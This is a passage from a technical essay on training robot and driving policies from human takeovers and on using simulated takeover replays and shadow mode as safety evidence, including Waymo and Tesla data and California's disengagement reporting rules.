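No one had demonstrated the sharp turn during training. The imitation policy lost sight of the person and couldn't recover, probably because the person rarely left the camera's view in the demonstrations. PVP4Real was trained in situations its own errors created, with a human there to correct it.

The experiment shows that the method can work with real cameras and control delays. But Peng and colleagues didn't test HG-DAgger on the robots, and it would also have collected corrections in those situations. Plain imitation lacks both the corrections and the negative labels, so the gains over it could come from either.

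### Extending a takeover into predicted states

HACO and PVP label the policy's action in states the human has steered into. Once the driver has moved away from the van, the log contains few examples of what to do closer to it, where an unsupervised policy would have ended up. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) creates training examples for those states too.

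Their method, predictive preference learning (PPL), works as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as steering 5° right.
2. A simulator predicts where the car would go if it repeated that action for ten steps, or one second.
3. The screen shows the predicted path, and the human takes over if it leads to a failure.
4. The system pairs the human's action with the policy's proposal. It adds this pair to the training data for the current state and for each of the first *L* predicted states.

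In the van example with *L* = 4, the system therefore records that 10° left is better than 5° right now and at four later points on the way to the van. These are preference pairs, and the policy trains on them with this loss:

−log σ(β log π(*a*<sub>h</sub> | *s*) − β log π(*a*<sub>n</sub> | *s*))

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability (or probability density, for continuous actions) that the policy gives to action *a* in state *s*, β is 0.1, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the human's action becomes more likely relative to the machine's. Unlike PVP, PPL needs no value network, because it changes the policy's probabilities directly. A second loss trains the policy to copy the human's actions in the states where they were recorded.

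A short horizon *L* covers too few of the dangerous states that the policy would reach by itself, but with a long one, the human's action may no longer fit the situation. Steering 10° left might still be right two steps later, but after a full second the car could already be too close to the van for that to help.

Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the human:

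shortfall = O(√(ε + δ<sub>pref</sub>) + δ<sub>dist</sub>)

δ<sub>dist</sub> measures the difference between the states in the preference data and those the policy visits. δ<sub>pref</sub> measures how far the copied pairs differ from what the human and the policy would do in each predicted state, and ε is the remaining training error. A longer horizon lowers δ<sub>dist</sub> but raises δ<sub>pref</sub>. In MetaDrive, success was highest at a horizon of *L* = 4, or 0.4 seconds, and declined at longer horizons. The horizon for a simulated nut-assembly task was *L* = 6, so the best horizon depends on the task.

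With a real person supervising each method in MetaDrive for 10,000 steps, PPL learned the most from the least human control:

| | Human steps | Success |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 5,200 | 23% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% |

The training took 12 minutes. PVP scored much lower here than in its own experiment, but it had only a quarter as many training steps.

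Cai and colleagues also tested what happens without the machine's action, using a trained program in place of the human supervisor.

| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| Full PPL | 81% |
| Random action in place of the machine's | 38% |
| Random action in place of the human's | 45% |
| Copy the human's action in the predicted states, with no negative label | 36% |
| Copy the human only in states where it acted | 42% |
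| Preference pairs only, with no copying | 4% |

These results are strong evidence that the negative label helps. Training on the human's action alone was not enough, even with the same predicted states. Replacing the machine's action with a random one removed almost all of the benefit, so the policy needed to learn to avoid the specific action it was about to take. The last row shows that the label cannot replace a demonstration.

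However, the program took over only when the predicted path included a crash, a road departure or very slow driving, so every negative label had a definite reason. People may take over less consistently. The experiments were also all run in simulation, where the predictor could be nearly perfect. PPL tolerated some error, reaching 78% success with a simple model of the car's motion that assumed all other traffic stood still.

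### Paired labels and single labels

A paired label only ranks two actions in the same state, so both could be good or both bad. A single label marks one action as good or bad by itself, so the good and bad examples can come from different moments.

In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose single labels for robot arms. They point out that a robot can't easily try two actions in the same situation, because the first action may change the scene, for example by knocking over a block.

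HAPO uses only executed actions, so it needs no record of what the policy would have done while the human was in control. It labels the robot's last ten actions before each takeover as bad and everything else as good, including the human's corrections, and trains the policy to avoid the bad actions. Sirius also treats pre-takeover actions as suspect, but ignores them.

The training measures how much more or less likely an action has become since the last round:

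*r* = log(π<sub>new</sub>(*a*) / π<sub>old</sub>(*a*))

A good action scores σ(*r* − *z*) and a bad one scores σ(*z* − *r*), where *z* measures how far the whole policy has moved. For example, if *z* is 0 and training halves the probability of a bad action, *r* is −0.69 and the score rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Comparing the new policy with the old one also helps preserve the old policy's abilities.

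HAPO trains vision-language-action models, which in these experiments represent each movement as a series of separate codes. Two codes can stand for almost the same movement, so the probability of a code is a poor guide to the size of the physical error. HAPO therefore converts the codes back into movements before weighting each example. A good action counts more if the policy's prediction is far from it, and a bad action counts more if the prediction is still close to it. HAPO doesn't penalise the command to open or close the gripper, because that command may be correct even when the arm is moving to the wrong place.

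Xia and colleagues first trained a model on 300 demonstrations for four simulated tasks, then collected 50 attempts per task with human takeovers.

| Training method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original model | 40.5% |
| DAgger-style copying | 39.0% |
| Sirius | 39.5% |
| Pairs with artificial negatives | 37.0% |
| Single labels without HAPO's weighting | 43.5% |
| HAPO | 48.0% |

The artificial negatives were the original model's predictions with random noise added. Their poor result agrees with the random-action test for PPL, since in both cases the policy learned to avoid actions it wasn't especially likely to take. HAPO's gain over copying is harder to interpret because HAPO, unlike the copying methods, also limits changes to the original model.

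Xia and colleagues trained a real robot arm to fit a square piece over a stick, using 100 demonstrations and 20 attempts with human takeovers. HAPO succeeded in 85% of 20 trials, while the original model and DAgger-style copying each succeeded in 65%. When the researchers changed where the stick could be, HAPO succeeded in 55%, the original model in 25% and copying in 10%.

HAPO's weakness is that its labels rely on a guess about which actions caused the takeover. If the operator reacts quickly, some of the ten actions before the takeover may have been fine. Paired labels avoid this guess, but they require a second action for the same state.

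### Preference training for driving

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses paired labels to train a driving policy in CARLA. The policy chooses from 4,096 possible paths and from short lists of throttle, brake and steering settings, then combines the two results. A rule-based program takes the place of the human supervisor. It receives complete and accurate data on the road and other vehicles, and it takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the policy's by more than a set amount.

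Each round of training has two stages. In the first, the policy learns to copy the program's actions from the original demonstrations and the takeovers from all rounds. The second stage uses preference pairs from the latest takeovers, with a loss similar to PPL's. In each pair, the program's action is preferred to the action the policy currently rates as most likely in that state, so the system recomputes the policy's action during training instead of using the logged one.

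This keeps the negative label up to date. In the van example, the policy may stop preferring 5° right but start preferring straight ahead, which would still hit the van. Training on the logged pair would keep lowering the probability of 5° right, while TakeAD would switch to lowering the probability of straight ahead. Once the policy rates the expert's action highest, the loss is zero. But after the negative action changes, it is no longer what the car would have done at the takeover.

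Liu and colleagues tested each stage separately on 220 routes. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for breaking traffic rules.

| Training | Driving score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning from takeovers | 61.8 | 25.4% |
| Copying only | 63.6 | 29.8% |
| Preference pairs only | 63.4 | 33.2% |
| Both, after one round | 65.9 | 34.9% |
| Both, after four rounds | 71.4 | 40.8% |

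The first four rounds used about 26,900 samples from takeovers, and a fifth brought no further improvement. Liu and colleagues argue that copying makes good actions more likely but doesn't suppress bad ones. The results fit that explanation, since adding the preference pairs raised success by 5 percentage points, or about 11 routes. But the preference stage also trained on the takeover data ten times, while the copying stage trained on its data only once. A fairer test would have given the copying stage the same amount of extra training.

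### When the machine's proposal was acceptable

Policies often propose reasonable actions during a takeover, as in the mug episode, where the robot's proposal eventually matched the operator's action. If the two actions are identical, most of these methods do little harm. HACO's gap is zero, and a preference pair of two identical actions has no effect on the policy. PVP pulls the action's value towards both +1 and −1, so the value settles at 0, which is neutral but lower than a correct action's value should be.

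The more serious problem is that the two actions can be different but equally good. For example, a car can pass a parked van or stop behind it. If the driver passes while the policy proposes to stop, every paired method treats stopping as worse. The pair doesn't show whether the driver was preventing an accident or just in a hurry.

Li and colleagues saw a related effect in HACO. The human supervisor usually slowed the car to get it out of danger, and the trained agents then drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions. Braking was right in an emergency, but the agents learned to be cautious elsewhere too.

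Using the overridden action as a negative label therefore makes training depend more on the supervisor's judgement. Peng and colleagues assume in PVP that the human always demonstrates the desired action, and they warn that poor demonstrations damage learning. In TakeAD, people inspected the data and removed cases where the expert program crashed, left its route or got stuck. This removes bad demonstrations, but not takeovers where the machine's plan would have worked just as well.

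## Takeover replays and shadow driving as evidence of safety

A preference pair marks the machine's action as worse because a person overrode it. Developers of self-driving cars can test that assumption by simulating what the car would have done without the takeover and checking whether it would have hit anything. They can combine the results from many takeovers to estimate how dangerous the car would be without its safety driver.

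This method is appealing because collisions are rare. A company that waits for them has to drive millions of miles, and some of the collisions will hurt people. A safety driver can prevent many of them, but then the crash record reflects the car and the driver together. In Robohub's *Google’s detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016), Brad Templeton, a consultant who had worked on Google's car, gives the example of a test car approaching jaywalking schoolchildren. A responsible driver takes over without waiting to see what the software does, and engineers later play out the scene in a simulator.

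Shadow mode carries even less risk and can run in cars that customers are driving anyway, but it covers only situations that arise when a human is driving.

### Google's first count of simulated contacts

Google's self-driving project, later Waymo, published an early count of this kind in a December 2015 report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The report covered 424,331 miles of automated driving over 14 months. In 272 cases, the software detected a failure and handed control to the driver. In another 69, the driver took over for safety reasons. The state has since changed its rules for these reports.

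Google's simulator predicted a contact in 13 of those 69 cases. Google's car would have caused ten of the contacts and another driver the other three. Two of the 13 involved traffic cones. By this estimate, about four out of five safety takeovers were not needed to avoid a contact.

Templeton quotes Chris Urmson, who headed engineering on the project, on how the rate changed:

| Period | Miles | Simulated contacts | Miles per contact |
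|---|---|---|---|
| Last 3 months of 2014 | About 53,000 | 8 | 6,600 |
| First 11 months of 2015 | About 370,000 | 5 | 74,000 |

The fall in simulated contacts is too large to plausibly be chance. Either better software or a move to easier roads would explain it. Meanwhile, the number of safety takeovers per month was rising, with 29 of the 69 in the last five months. This rise doesn't show that the software was getting worse, because the cars were also driving more and Google told its drivers to take over whenever they had doubts. But takeover counts alone would not have revealed the improvement in simulated contacts.

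Google also reported that its cars had driven more than 230,000 miles from April to November 2015 without a simulated contact. The monthly table in the same report shows simulated contacts in both April and November, so the stretch must start after the last contact in April and end before the first in November. Templeton called the stretch "cherry-picked". Any series of scattered events has a longest gap, and calculating the rate over that gap alone makes it look lower than it is.

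The rate for all 11 months, one contact per 74,000 miles, is a fairer summary. But it is based on only five events, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about one contact per 32,000 miles to one per 228,000.

The right human baseline for this rate is also unclear. Templeton gives three figures for human drivers: one accident per 500,000 miles if only police reports count, one per 250,000 by insurers' estimates, and perhaps one contact per 100,000 miles if every scraped kerb and parking-lot touch counts. Depending on the figure used, Google's cars could have been anywhere from slightly worse than people to almost seven times worse. The 100,000-mile figure is the closest match, since the simulated contacts included traffic cones, but it is the least certain.

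The 272 detected failures are a separate problem, because replaying the driving software only shows how it would have steered and braked if it had kept working. Waymo's *Disengagement Report* (2016) gives examples of these failures, such as a broken wire between the main and backup systems or odd readings from the sensors that measure acceleration. To learn how a broken wire would have affected the car, engineers would have to simulate the fault as well.

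The 2016 report covers 635,868 miles and 124 reportable disengagements. It describes the same kind of replay, but the simulator could also create thousands of variations on each event, with road users moving at slightly different times, speeds and angles. A contact that appears in most variations is better evidence of danger than one that depends on exact timing. But the report's main text gives no count of simulated contacts, so a reader could not use it to continue the 2015 trend.

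### How Waymo replays a takeover

Waymo gave a much fuller account four years later. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) listed every actual and simulated contact in a year of supervised driving around Phoenix, Arizona, and explained how the company had determined them.

1. Waymo restarts the driving software in a simulator. The simulated car has the position, orientation, speed and acceleration that the real car had just before the takeover, and the software receives the recorded sensor data. The simulation covers only the next few seconds.
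2. The simulator checks whether the car's new path overlaps at any moment with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, Waymo replaces that road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have reacted to the simulated car. The model brakes or swerves after a realistic delay and within the limits of what people and vehicles can do.
4. If there is still a contact, Waymo grades its severity from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the car hit.

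Schwall and colleagues explain the third step with a hypothetical case. A Waymo car sees a pedestrian on the pavement near a crossing and starts to slow down. The human operator judges that the pedestrian won't cross, takes over and returns to the original speed. Without the takeover, the software would have slowed much more before driving on.

The driver behind the Waymo never braked, because the operator's takeover made braking unnecessary. In the simulation the Waymo slows down, so if the simulator replays that driver's recorded path, the car behind hits the Waymo. The collision is unrealistic, since a driver who saw the Waymo slowing would probably have slowed too. The reaction model lets the driver behind respond, and the contact counts only if that response comes too late.

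This procedure can remove a false contact, but it can also miss a real one. Waymo models reactions only when its car's simulated path overlaps another road user's recorded path. Suppose a driver starts to pull out of a side road, then stops after seeing the operator brake hard. In the simulation the Waymo car may not brake, but the other driver's recorded path still ends in a stop. The paths don't overlap, so the event counts as safe, even though the other driver might have kept going if the Waymo car hadn't braked.

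The result can also depend on small differences in how people react. At 45 miles per hour, the highest speed limit on the roads in the study, a following driver who brakes half a second later travels about another 10 metres at full speed. Waymo based its models on data from real human collisions and near misses, but each model gives only one response to a given situation. Schwall and colleagues suggest that using a range of responses, each with a probability, could be an improvement.

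Waymo replayed each takeover with the software version that was driving at the time. It could have used newer software, but engineers had used those same events to improve it, so good results would have been weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. Rerunning old takeovers on new software is still useful for engineering, and Waymo keeps a library of them for that purpose.

### The results from 6.1 million miles

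The study covered 6.1 million miles with an operator at the wheel in 2019, and 65,000 miles with no one at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. The cars had 20 actual contacts. In 27 other cases, an operator took over and the simulation predicted a contact without the takeover. In two of the 20 actual contacts, the operator had already taken over, and the simulation predicted a somewhat worse collision without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues counted those two as simulated, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

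They graded each one on a standard scale from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (critical injuries possible). S1 means at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse.

| Severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 14 | 16 |
| S1, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| S1, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| S2 or S3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Five of the eight most severe events were simulated. With an operator at the wheel, the figure was five of seven, because one of the three actual airbag crashes happened to a driverless car. These counts are the study's best evidence for replaying takeovers, because a list of actual crashes would have left out most of the serious situations the cars got into.

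The eight events were:

| Event | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | Simulated | A car on the wrong side of the road at night hit the stopped Waymo at 29 mph |
| B | Actual | A car ran into the back of a driverless Waymo |
| C | Actual | A car doing 57 mph in a 35 mph zone ran into the back of a Waymo |
| D | Simulated | A lorry failed to stop at a stop sign; the Waymo braked from 44 to 31 mph before impact |
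| E | Actual | A car drove through a red light at 36 mph |
| F | Simulated | A car came out of a driveway from behind an obstruction; the Waymo slowed by 23 mph |
| G | Simulated | A car came out of a driveway from behind an obstruction; the Waymo had little time to slow |
| H | Simulated | A car turned left across the Waymo's path; the Waymo slowed by 12 mph |

Schwall and colleagues emphasise that another road user broke a rule or made an error in all eight, and in nearly all of the 47 contacts. None of the 47 involved a Waymo leaving the road or hitting a fixed object. Those types of crash account for 27% of deaths from human driving on comparable roads.

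But a contact can be avoidable even when another driver is to blame. In 27 cases, a human operator prevented a contact that Waymo estimates the software would not have avoided. In four of the simulated contacts, the Waymo was slowing for a right turn with its indicator on when a car tried to pass on the right. The other driver was taking a risk, but the operator took over each time, while the simulated software went ahead with the turn.

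This doesn't mean that an ordinary driver would have done better than the software. Schwall and colleagues expected Waymo's operators to be better at avoiding collisions than a person in a normal driving role. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving and monitored them for drowsiness. Their only task was to watch the road and the car.

The outcome of Event A depended on an assumption about the other driver. The simulated Waymo car detected the oncoming car, braked fully and stopped. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react and would have continued along the recorded path. If the driver had noticed the stopped car and swerved, the study would have had one fewer airbag-level event. Such assumptions can also make the results look too safe, since a simulated near miss might have been a collision if the other driver had looked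 away at the wrong moment.

Waymo also reported that more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. Waymo counted every time automated mode switched off, and only a tiny fraction of these disengagements were related to safety, so the percentage doesn't show that safety drivers nearly always intervene without reason. If it refers to the same 2019 driving, 29 contacts imply more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. The share of safety takeovers that prevented a contact would be more informative. For Google in 2015, it was 13 out of 69, or 19%.

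The rate of simulated contacts was about one per 210,000 miles, compared with one per 33,000 in Google's whole 2015 report. The lower rate is encouraging, but the locations, simulators and counting rules differed. Also, 6.1 million miles is too little driving to measure the rate of the worst crashes. If a type of crash never happened over that distance, its true rate could still be as high as one per two million miles, at the 95% confidence level. Waymo therefore used other tests for severe collisions, including staged scenarios on closed courses.

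By 2026 Waymo wanted simulated traffic to react throughout a test. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replaying recorded data "insufficient". Reactive simulations can also include events that no test car has met, but those scenes don't come from real takeovers, and their results depend more on the simulator.

### Tesla's shadow mode

Tesla's approach began with customers' cars. *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) describes a plan to let the cars brake on radar alone, without waiting for a camera to confirm an obstacle. But metal reflects radar strongly, so a discarded drinks can could look like a large obstacle, and an overhead sign on a rise in the road could appear to be in the car's path.

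Tesla planned to have each car compare when it would have braked with what the driver did, without braking itself. If several cars drove safely past an object that the radar had flagged, Tesla would list the object's location as harmless. Once the data showed that false alarms would be rare, the cars would begin braking gently. They would brake fully only when the system was about 99.99% certain of a collision.

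This is a sound use of would-have actions because the driver's behaviour answers the question. If the software would have braked for a sign and the driver passed under it safely, the braking was unnecessary. No simulation is needed. Other combinations show less:

| | Driver brakes | Driver passes safely without braking |
|---|---|---|
| Software would brake | They agree, but the software might have braked too late or too gently | Probable false alarm |
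| Software would not brake | The software missed a danger, was about to brake, or the driver was being cautious | They agree, and there was probably no danger |

In October 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company would build self-driving hardware into all its new cars and run the software in shadow mode (Chapman, *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*, 2016). The cars would record when the software might have avoided or caused an accident. Before letting the software drive, Musk hoped to show regulators, with statistically significant data, that it would prevent crashes and save lives.

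Supporting that claim takes much more than comparing braking. Tesla would have to work out whether braking half a second earlier would have prevented a crash, or whether an action the car never took would have caused one. Both require the kind of simulation that Waymo used.

Crashes that the software might have prevented are also easier to find than crashes it would have caused. When a customer crashes, Tesla can look up what the software was about to do. When the software would have caused a crash but the driver avoided it, the only sign is a brief difference between the software's output and the driver's actions during an uneventful drive. A company that examined only real crashes would find many that the software might have prevented and none that it would have added, so a fair test has to search ordinary driving just as carefully.

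Tesla's next detailed statement was a letter to California about its 2017 testing. Automotive Testing Technology International published long extracts in February 2018. Tesla wrote that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing features in shadow mode and that it could draw on "billions of miles" of real driving. Tesla could compare these features with its existing Autopilot system and with human drivers.

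In the same letter, Tesla reported that it had not tested any car on California's public roads that year in what the state defined as autonomous mode, and so had no disengagements. The letter gave the size of the fleet and the scale of the data, but no crash count, false-alarm rate or comparison with drivers that a regulator could have used to judge the software.

### From safety evidence to training data

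At an investor event in April 2019, Tesla gave an example of shadow mode in use. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) describes a neural network that predicted when a car in the next lane was about to move in front of the Tesla. Tesla first ran the network in shadow mode, then switched it on in customers' cars about three months before the event.

Shadow mode suits this task well. The network predicts that a car will cut in, and a few seconds later the cameras show whether it did. The other driver cannot see the prediction, so it doesn't affect what happens. If a network makes 1,000 predictions and the cars cut in 850 times, 15% of its predictions were false. Engineers can also count the cut-ins that the network didn't predict, which gives the rate of missed events.

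A choice of action is harder to check, because the recording shows only the result of what the driver did. Safe driving requires accurate predictions, but software can predict a cut-in correctly and still respond badly. The 2019 example therefore supports shadow mode as a test of the software's perception and predictions, but it is much weaker evidence about how safely the software would drive.

Musk also explained at the event that the network watches and learns both when Autopilot is on and when it is off. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) called this the first definitive answer to a question its writer had been asking for years. Even people who followed Tesla closely had not known how much it used shadow mode.

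By 2021, Tesla was describing shadow mode mainly as a way to find training examples. In a talk that year, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said the company had gone through its shadow-mode loop seven times to build a dataset for a new version of Autopilot, according to a summary in the newsletter Dynamically Typed. The dataset contained a million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects. This is a substantial use of shadow data, but the size of a training set doesn't show how many crashes the resulting software would prevent.

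In 2026, Tesla's public argument for safety uses data from cars that its software is driving. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while an attentive driver stays ready to take over. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that the fleet had passed 10 billion miles, the amount of data Musk said in January was needed for "safe unsupervised" driving. According to The Next Web, Tesla's safety page lists one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver.

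These are real outcomes, which is an advantage over any simulation. But they measure the software and an attentive person together, so a crash that the driver prevents by taking over isn't counted. In Waymo's supervised driving, five of the seven airbag-level events came from replayed takeovers, so a count of real crashes would have included only two. That ratio can't be assumed to hold for Tesla, whose drivers are ordinary customers, but it shows that prevented crashes can be too numerous to ignore.

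The comparison with other drivers also has problems. In a June 2026 letter to the US road safety regulator, Senator Markey's office (2026) objected that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. In many crashes a vehicle is towed but no airbag deploys, so this makes Tesla's cars look safer than a like-for-like comparison would.

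Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence on FSD, compares driving with and without the system. Tesla acknowledges that drivers choose when to switch it on and may prefer easier roads, better light or lighter traffic. Tesla separates the results by road type and adds tests on fixed routes in six European cities. Fixed routes remove the driver's choice of where to use the system but cover far fewer situations than the customer fleet.

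The tally that Musk described in 2016 would have shown how often the software, acting alone, would have avoided or caused a crash. Tesla can't get that figure from billions of supervised miles unless it also works out what would have happened after each takeover.

### Checking replays against driverless cars

If replays can predict what a car would do without a safety driver, their predictions should match the car's record once the driver is gone. Waymo's cars now have a long driverless record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) compares it with the record of human drivers. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that US insurers fund.

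Companies must report many minor incidents that an ordinary driver would not report to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They compared crashes per million miles with police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas and years.

| Type of crash | Waymo's driverless rate compared with human drivers |
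|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Waymo hits the vehicle ahead | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle hits the Waymo from behind | 40% lower |

This is strong evidence that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people do in the places where they operate. Part of the pattern also resembles the 2019 data, in which a Waymo struck the vehicle ahead in only one of 16 rear-end contacts, a simulated one. But the IIHS study does not test whether the replays were accurate, because it compares Waymo with human drivers rather than with Waymo's own predictions. It also leaves out the light touches that made up much of the 2019 count.

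A direct check is difficult mainly because Waymo keeps changing the software. The 2019 replays estimated what the 2019 software would have done, but most of the driverless miles came later. Waymo also used the simulated contacts to decide what to fix. If a replay correctly predicts that the car will turn into someone passing on the right, engineers change the software so that it won't. If no such crashes occur later, the prediction may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the fix worked.

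Waymo's 2020 study includes a small amount of driverless driving that can be compared with its supervised driving. The supervised cars had 46 actual or simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles, or about 7.5 per million. At that rate, the driverless cars should have had about 0.5 contacts in their 65,000 miles, and they had one. If the predicted rate were exactly right, there would be a 39% chance of at least one contact. The result fits the replays, but it would also fit a true rate several times higher or lower.

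Waymo had passed 200 million fully autonomous miles by August 2026, so mileage no longer limits a check of predicted contacts against actual ones. At the 2019 rate, about 30 contacts would be expected in four million miles. A proper check would need the same software version to drive with and without operators, on the same roads and in the same months. Waymo would publish the number of contacts predicted from the supervised cars next to the actual number from the driverless ones, counting light touches in both.

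A developer could check part of the method without waiting for a record of driverless driving. It could start the simulation at a random moment in an ordinary drive, one in which nobody took over, and compare the next few seconds with what the car actually did. A mismatch would reveal errors in the simulated vehicle or in the way the software was rerun. But few ordinary drives contain an emergency, so this would hardly test the models of how other people brake and swerve, and the predicted collisions depend most on those models.

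## The case that takeover records tell outsiders little

A developer can check its own replays because it has the logs, software and simulator, but regulators and the public see only what the company gives them. In California, that was mostly a count of disengagements with a short description of each. The state required these reports from 2014 and abolished them in rules adopted on 28 April 2026. Critics had long argued that the reports gave little information about how safe the cars were, and the regulator came to agree.

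### The old duty and the new one

Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reproduces the original order. Every company testing self-driving cars on public roads had to report its disengagements each year, along with the miles each car drove, the type of road and the circumstances of each disengagement, such as bad weather or roadworks. If the technology failed, the company also had to report how long the driver took to take control after the alert.

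The last reports cover the year to 30 November 2025 and more than 9 million test miles, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), an announcement by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Nearly half of those miles, 4.192 million, were driverless, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV's announcement gives no total for disengagements and describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

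The reporting duty also applied only to testing. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but the reports did not cover its commercial service.

The new rules, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, replace the annual report with several monthly ones:

- **System failures:** a test driver takes over in response to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. The company gives the time, place and cause.
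- **Immobilizations:** a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it or retrieve it.
- **Hard braking:** on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more, a test car in automated mode slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.
- **Mileage:** the company reports the miles its cars drove in automated mode.

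Most of these duties extend to commercial services, which is a clear improvement. The DMV previously learned about immobilized cars from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly.

### Whether the old rule covered every deactivation

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains the repeal by saying disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It says the old rule covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary ones.

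Google's 2015 filing quoted a narrower definition. A deactivation counted only if it followed a detected failure of the technology, or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. Switching off the system at the end of a planned route did not count.

The definition did not broaden later. The amendment history in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* shows that the DMV renumbered the section in 2018 and added a clause for driverless cars, but kept the original wording for cars with a test driver. The amendments in 2021 and 2024 concerned the reporting form. The same definition was still in force in January 2025, and the Assembly repeated it in its June 2026 account of the repealed rule.

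The DMV's description is therefore partly wrong. A precautionary takeover could count if the company judged that safety had required it, but a routine one did not. Excluding routine takeovers can change the numbers substantially. Google had 341 reportable disengagements in 2015, or one every 1,244 miles, while Waymo's later Phoenix study counted every deactivation and recorded at least one every 210 miles.

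If routine events were filling the reports, the DMV could have enforced its existing definition. The better arguments for repeal apply even to a company that followed the definition exactly.

### Why a count of takeovers can mislead

The definition left companies to decide when safety had required a takeover. If a driver braked for a cyclist, one company might report the event while another left it out, having concluded that the car was about to stop anyway. Readers can also find different trends in an honest filing, depending on which events they pick. Automotive Fleet quotes Google's figures for one type of disengagement, which fell from one every 785 miles in late 2014 to one every 5,318 miles a year later. Over the same period, the monthly number of safety takeovers rose.

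Routes differ too, and a driver has fewer reasons to take over on an empty suburban road than in central San Francisco. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Apple went from about one mile per disengagement to 118 in a single year while greatly reducing its test mileage. Better software could explain the change, but so could easier roads or a different way of counting. Waymo said in 2020 that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system's capabilities, but it didn't reject takeover data altogether, since it published its own replays of takeovers that year.

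A cautious driver also raises the count. If two companies drove the same distance on similar roads and reported every takeover their drivers thought safety required, the one with more cautious drivers would tend to report more.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to drivers | Take over if in doubt | Wait until a collision looks likely |
| Miles driven | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Collisions the software would have had alone | 5 | 20 |
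| Collisions the drivers prevented | 5 | 18 |
| Takeovers that prevented no collision | 95 | 7 |
| Total takeovers reported | 100 | 25 |
| Miles per takeover | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Actual collisions | 0 | 2 |

Without a driver, Company B's software would have had four times as many collisions as Company A's, yet the published count makes it look four times better. Both actual collisions happened to Company B, which correctly suggests that its software is worse, but two collisions are weak evidence. If the companies had the same true collision rate, both collisions would still happen to the same company half the time.

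Publishing the count also gives Company A a reason to change its instructions to drivers. If its drivers waited longer and made only 20 unnecessary takeovers instead of 95, it would report 25 in total and match Company B without improving its software. But a car at 35 mph travels about 16 metres in every extra second a driver waits, so drivers might no longer be able to prevent some of the five collisions.

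This is an argument about incentives, not a documented case of a company telling its drivers to wait. Google told its drivers not to wait, even though it had to publish the results. But if another company's drivers had waited, the reports would not have shown it, because they listed the takeovers that happened and not how long a driver had hesitated. The 2014 rule did ask for the driver's response time after a failure alert, but the 2018 version dropped that field, which would not have covered a driver who acted without an alert anyway.

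### What the new count may leave out

The new duty reduces some of these problems. A takeover made out of caution no longer counts unless there was a malfunction, so companies have less reason to discourage caution. The DMV also requires companies to report every qualifying failure "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company can't omit one because its own simulator predicted a harmless outcome.

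But the company decides whether there was a malfunction. Suppose a car's sensors and computers work normally, but its software misjudges a gap in traffic and the driver brakes. The definition includes degraded performance, so one company might report a failure, while another might argue that the system worked as designed and made a poor choice.

The software-detected failures in Google's 2015 report would probably fit the new definition. The drivers' safety takeovers, which accounted for all of the simulated contacts, would fit only if Google attributed them to a malfunction. The new count could therefore leave out the takeovers with the most direct evidence of danger.

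The braking reports don't fill this gap, because they cover braking by the automated system, not by the person who overrides it. They also have a similar problem to the old count, since hard braking can be the right response to a child running into the road. The DMV limited the reports to faster roads partly because it feared the public would misread good braking as a sign of danger.

The old reports had some value beyond the totals. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used them to develop an initial classification of what causes disengagements. The new failure reports also describe causes, but researchers will no longer get a description for takeovers that companies don't attribute to a malfunction.

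### Using would-have actions instead of a count

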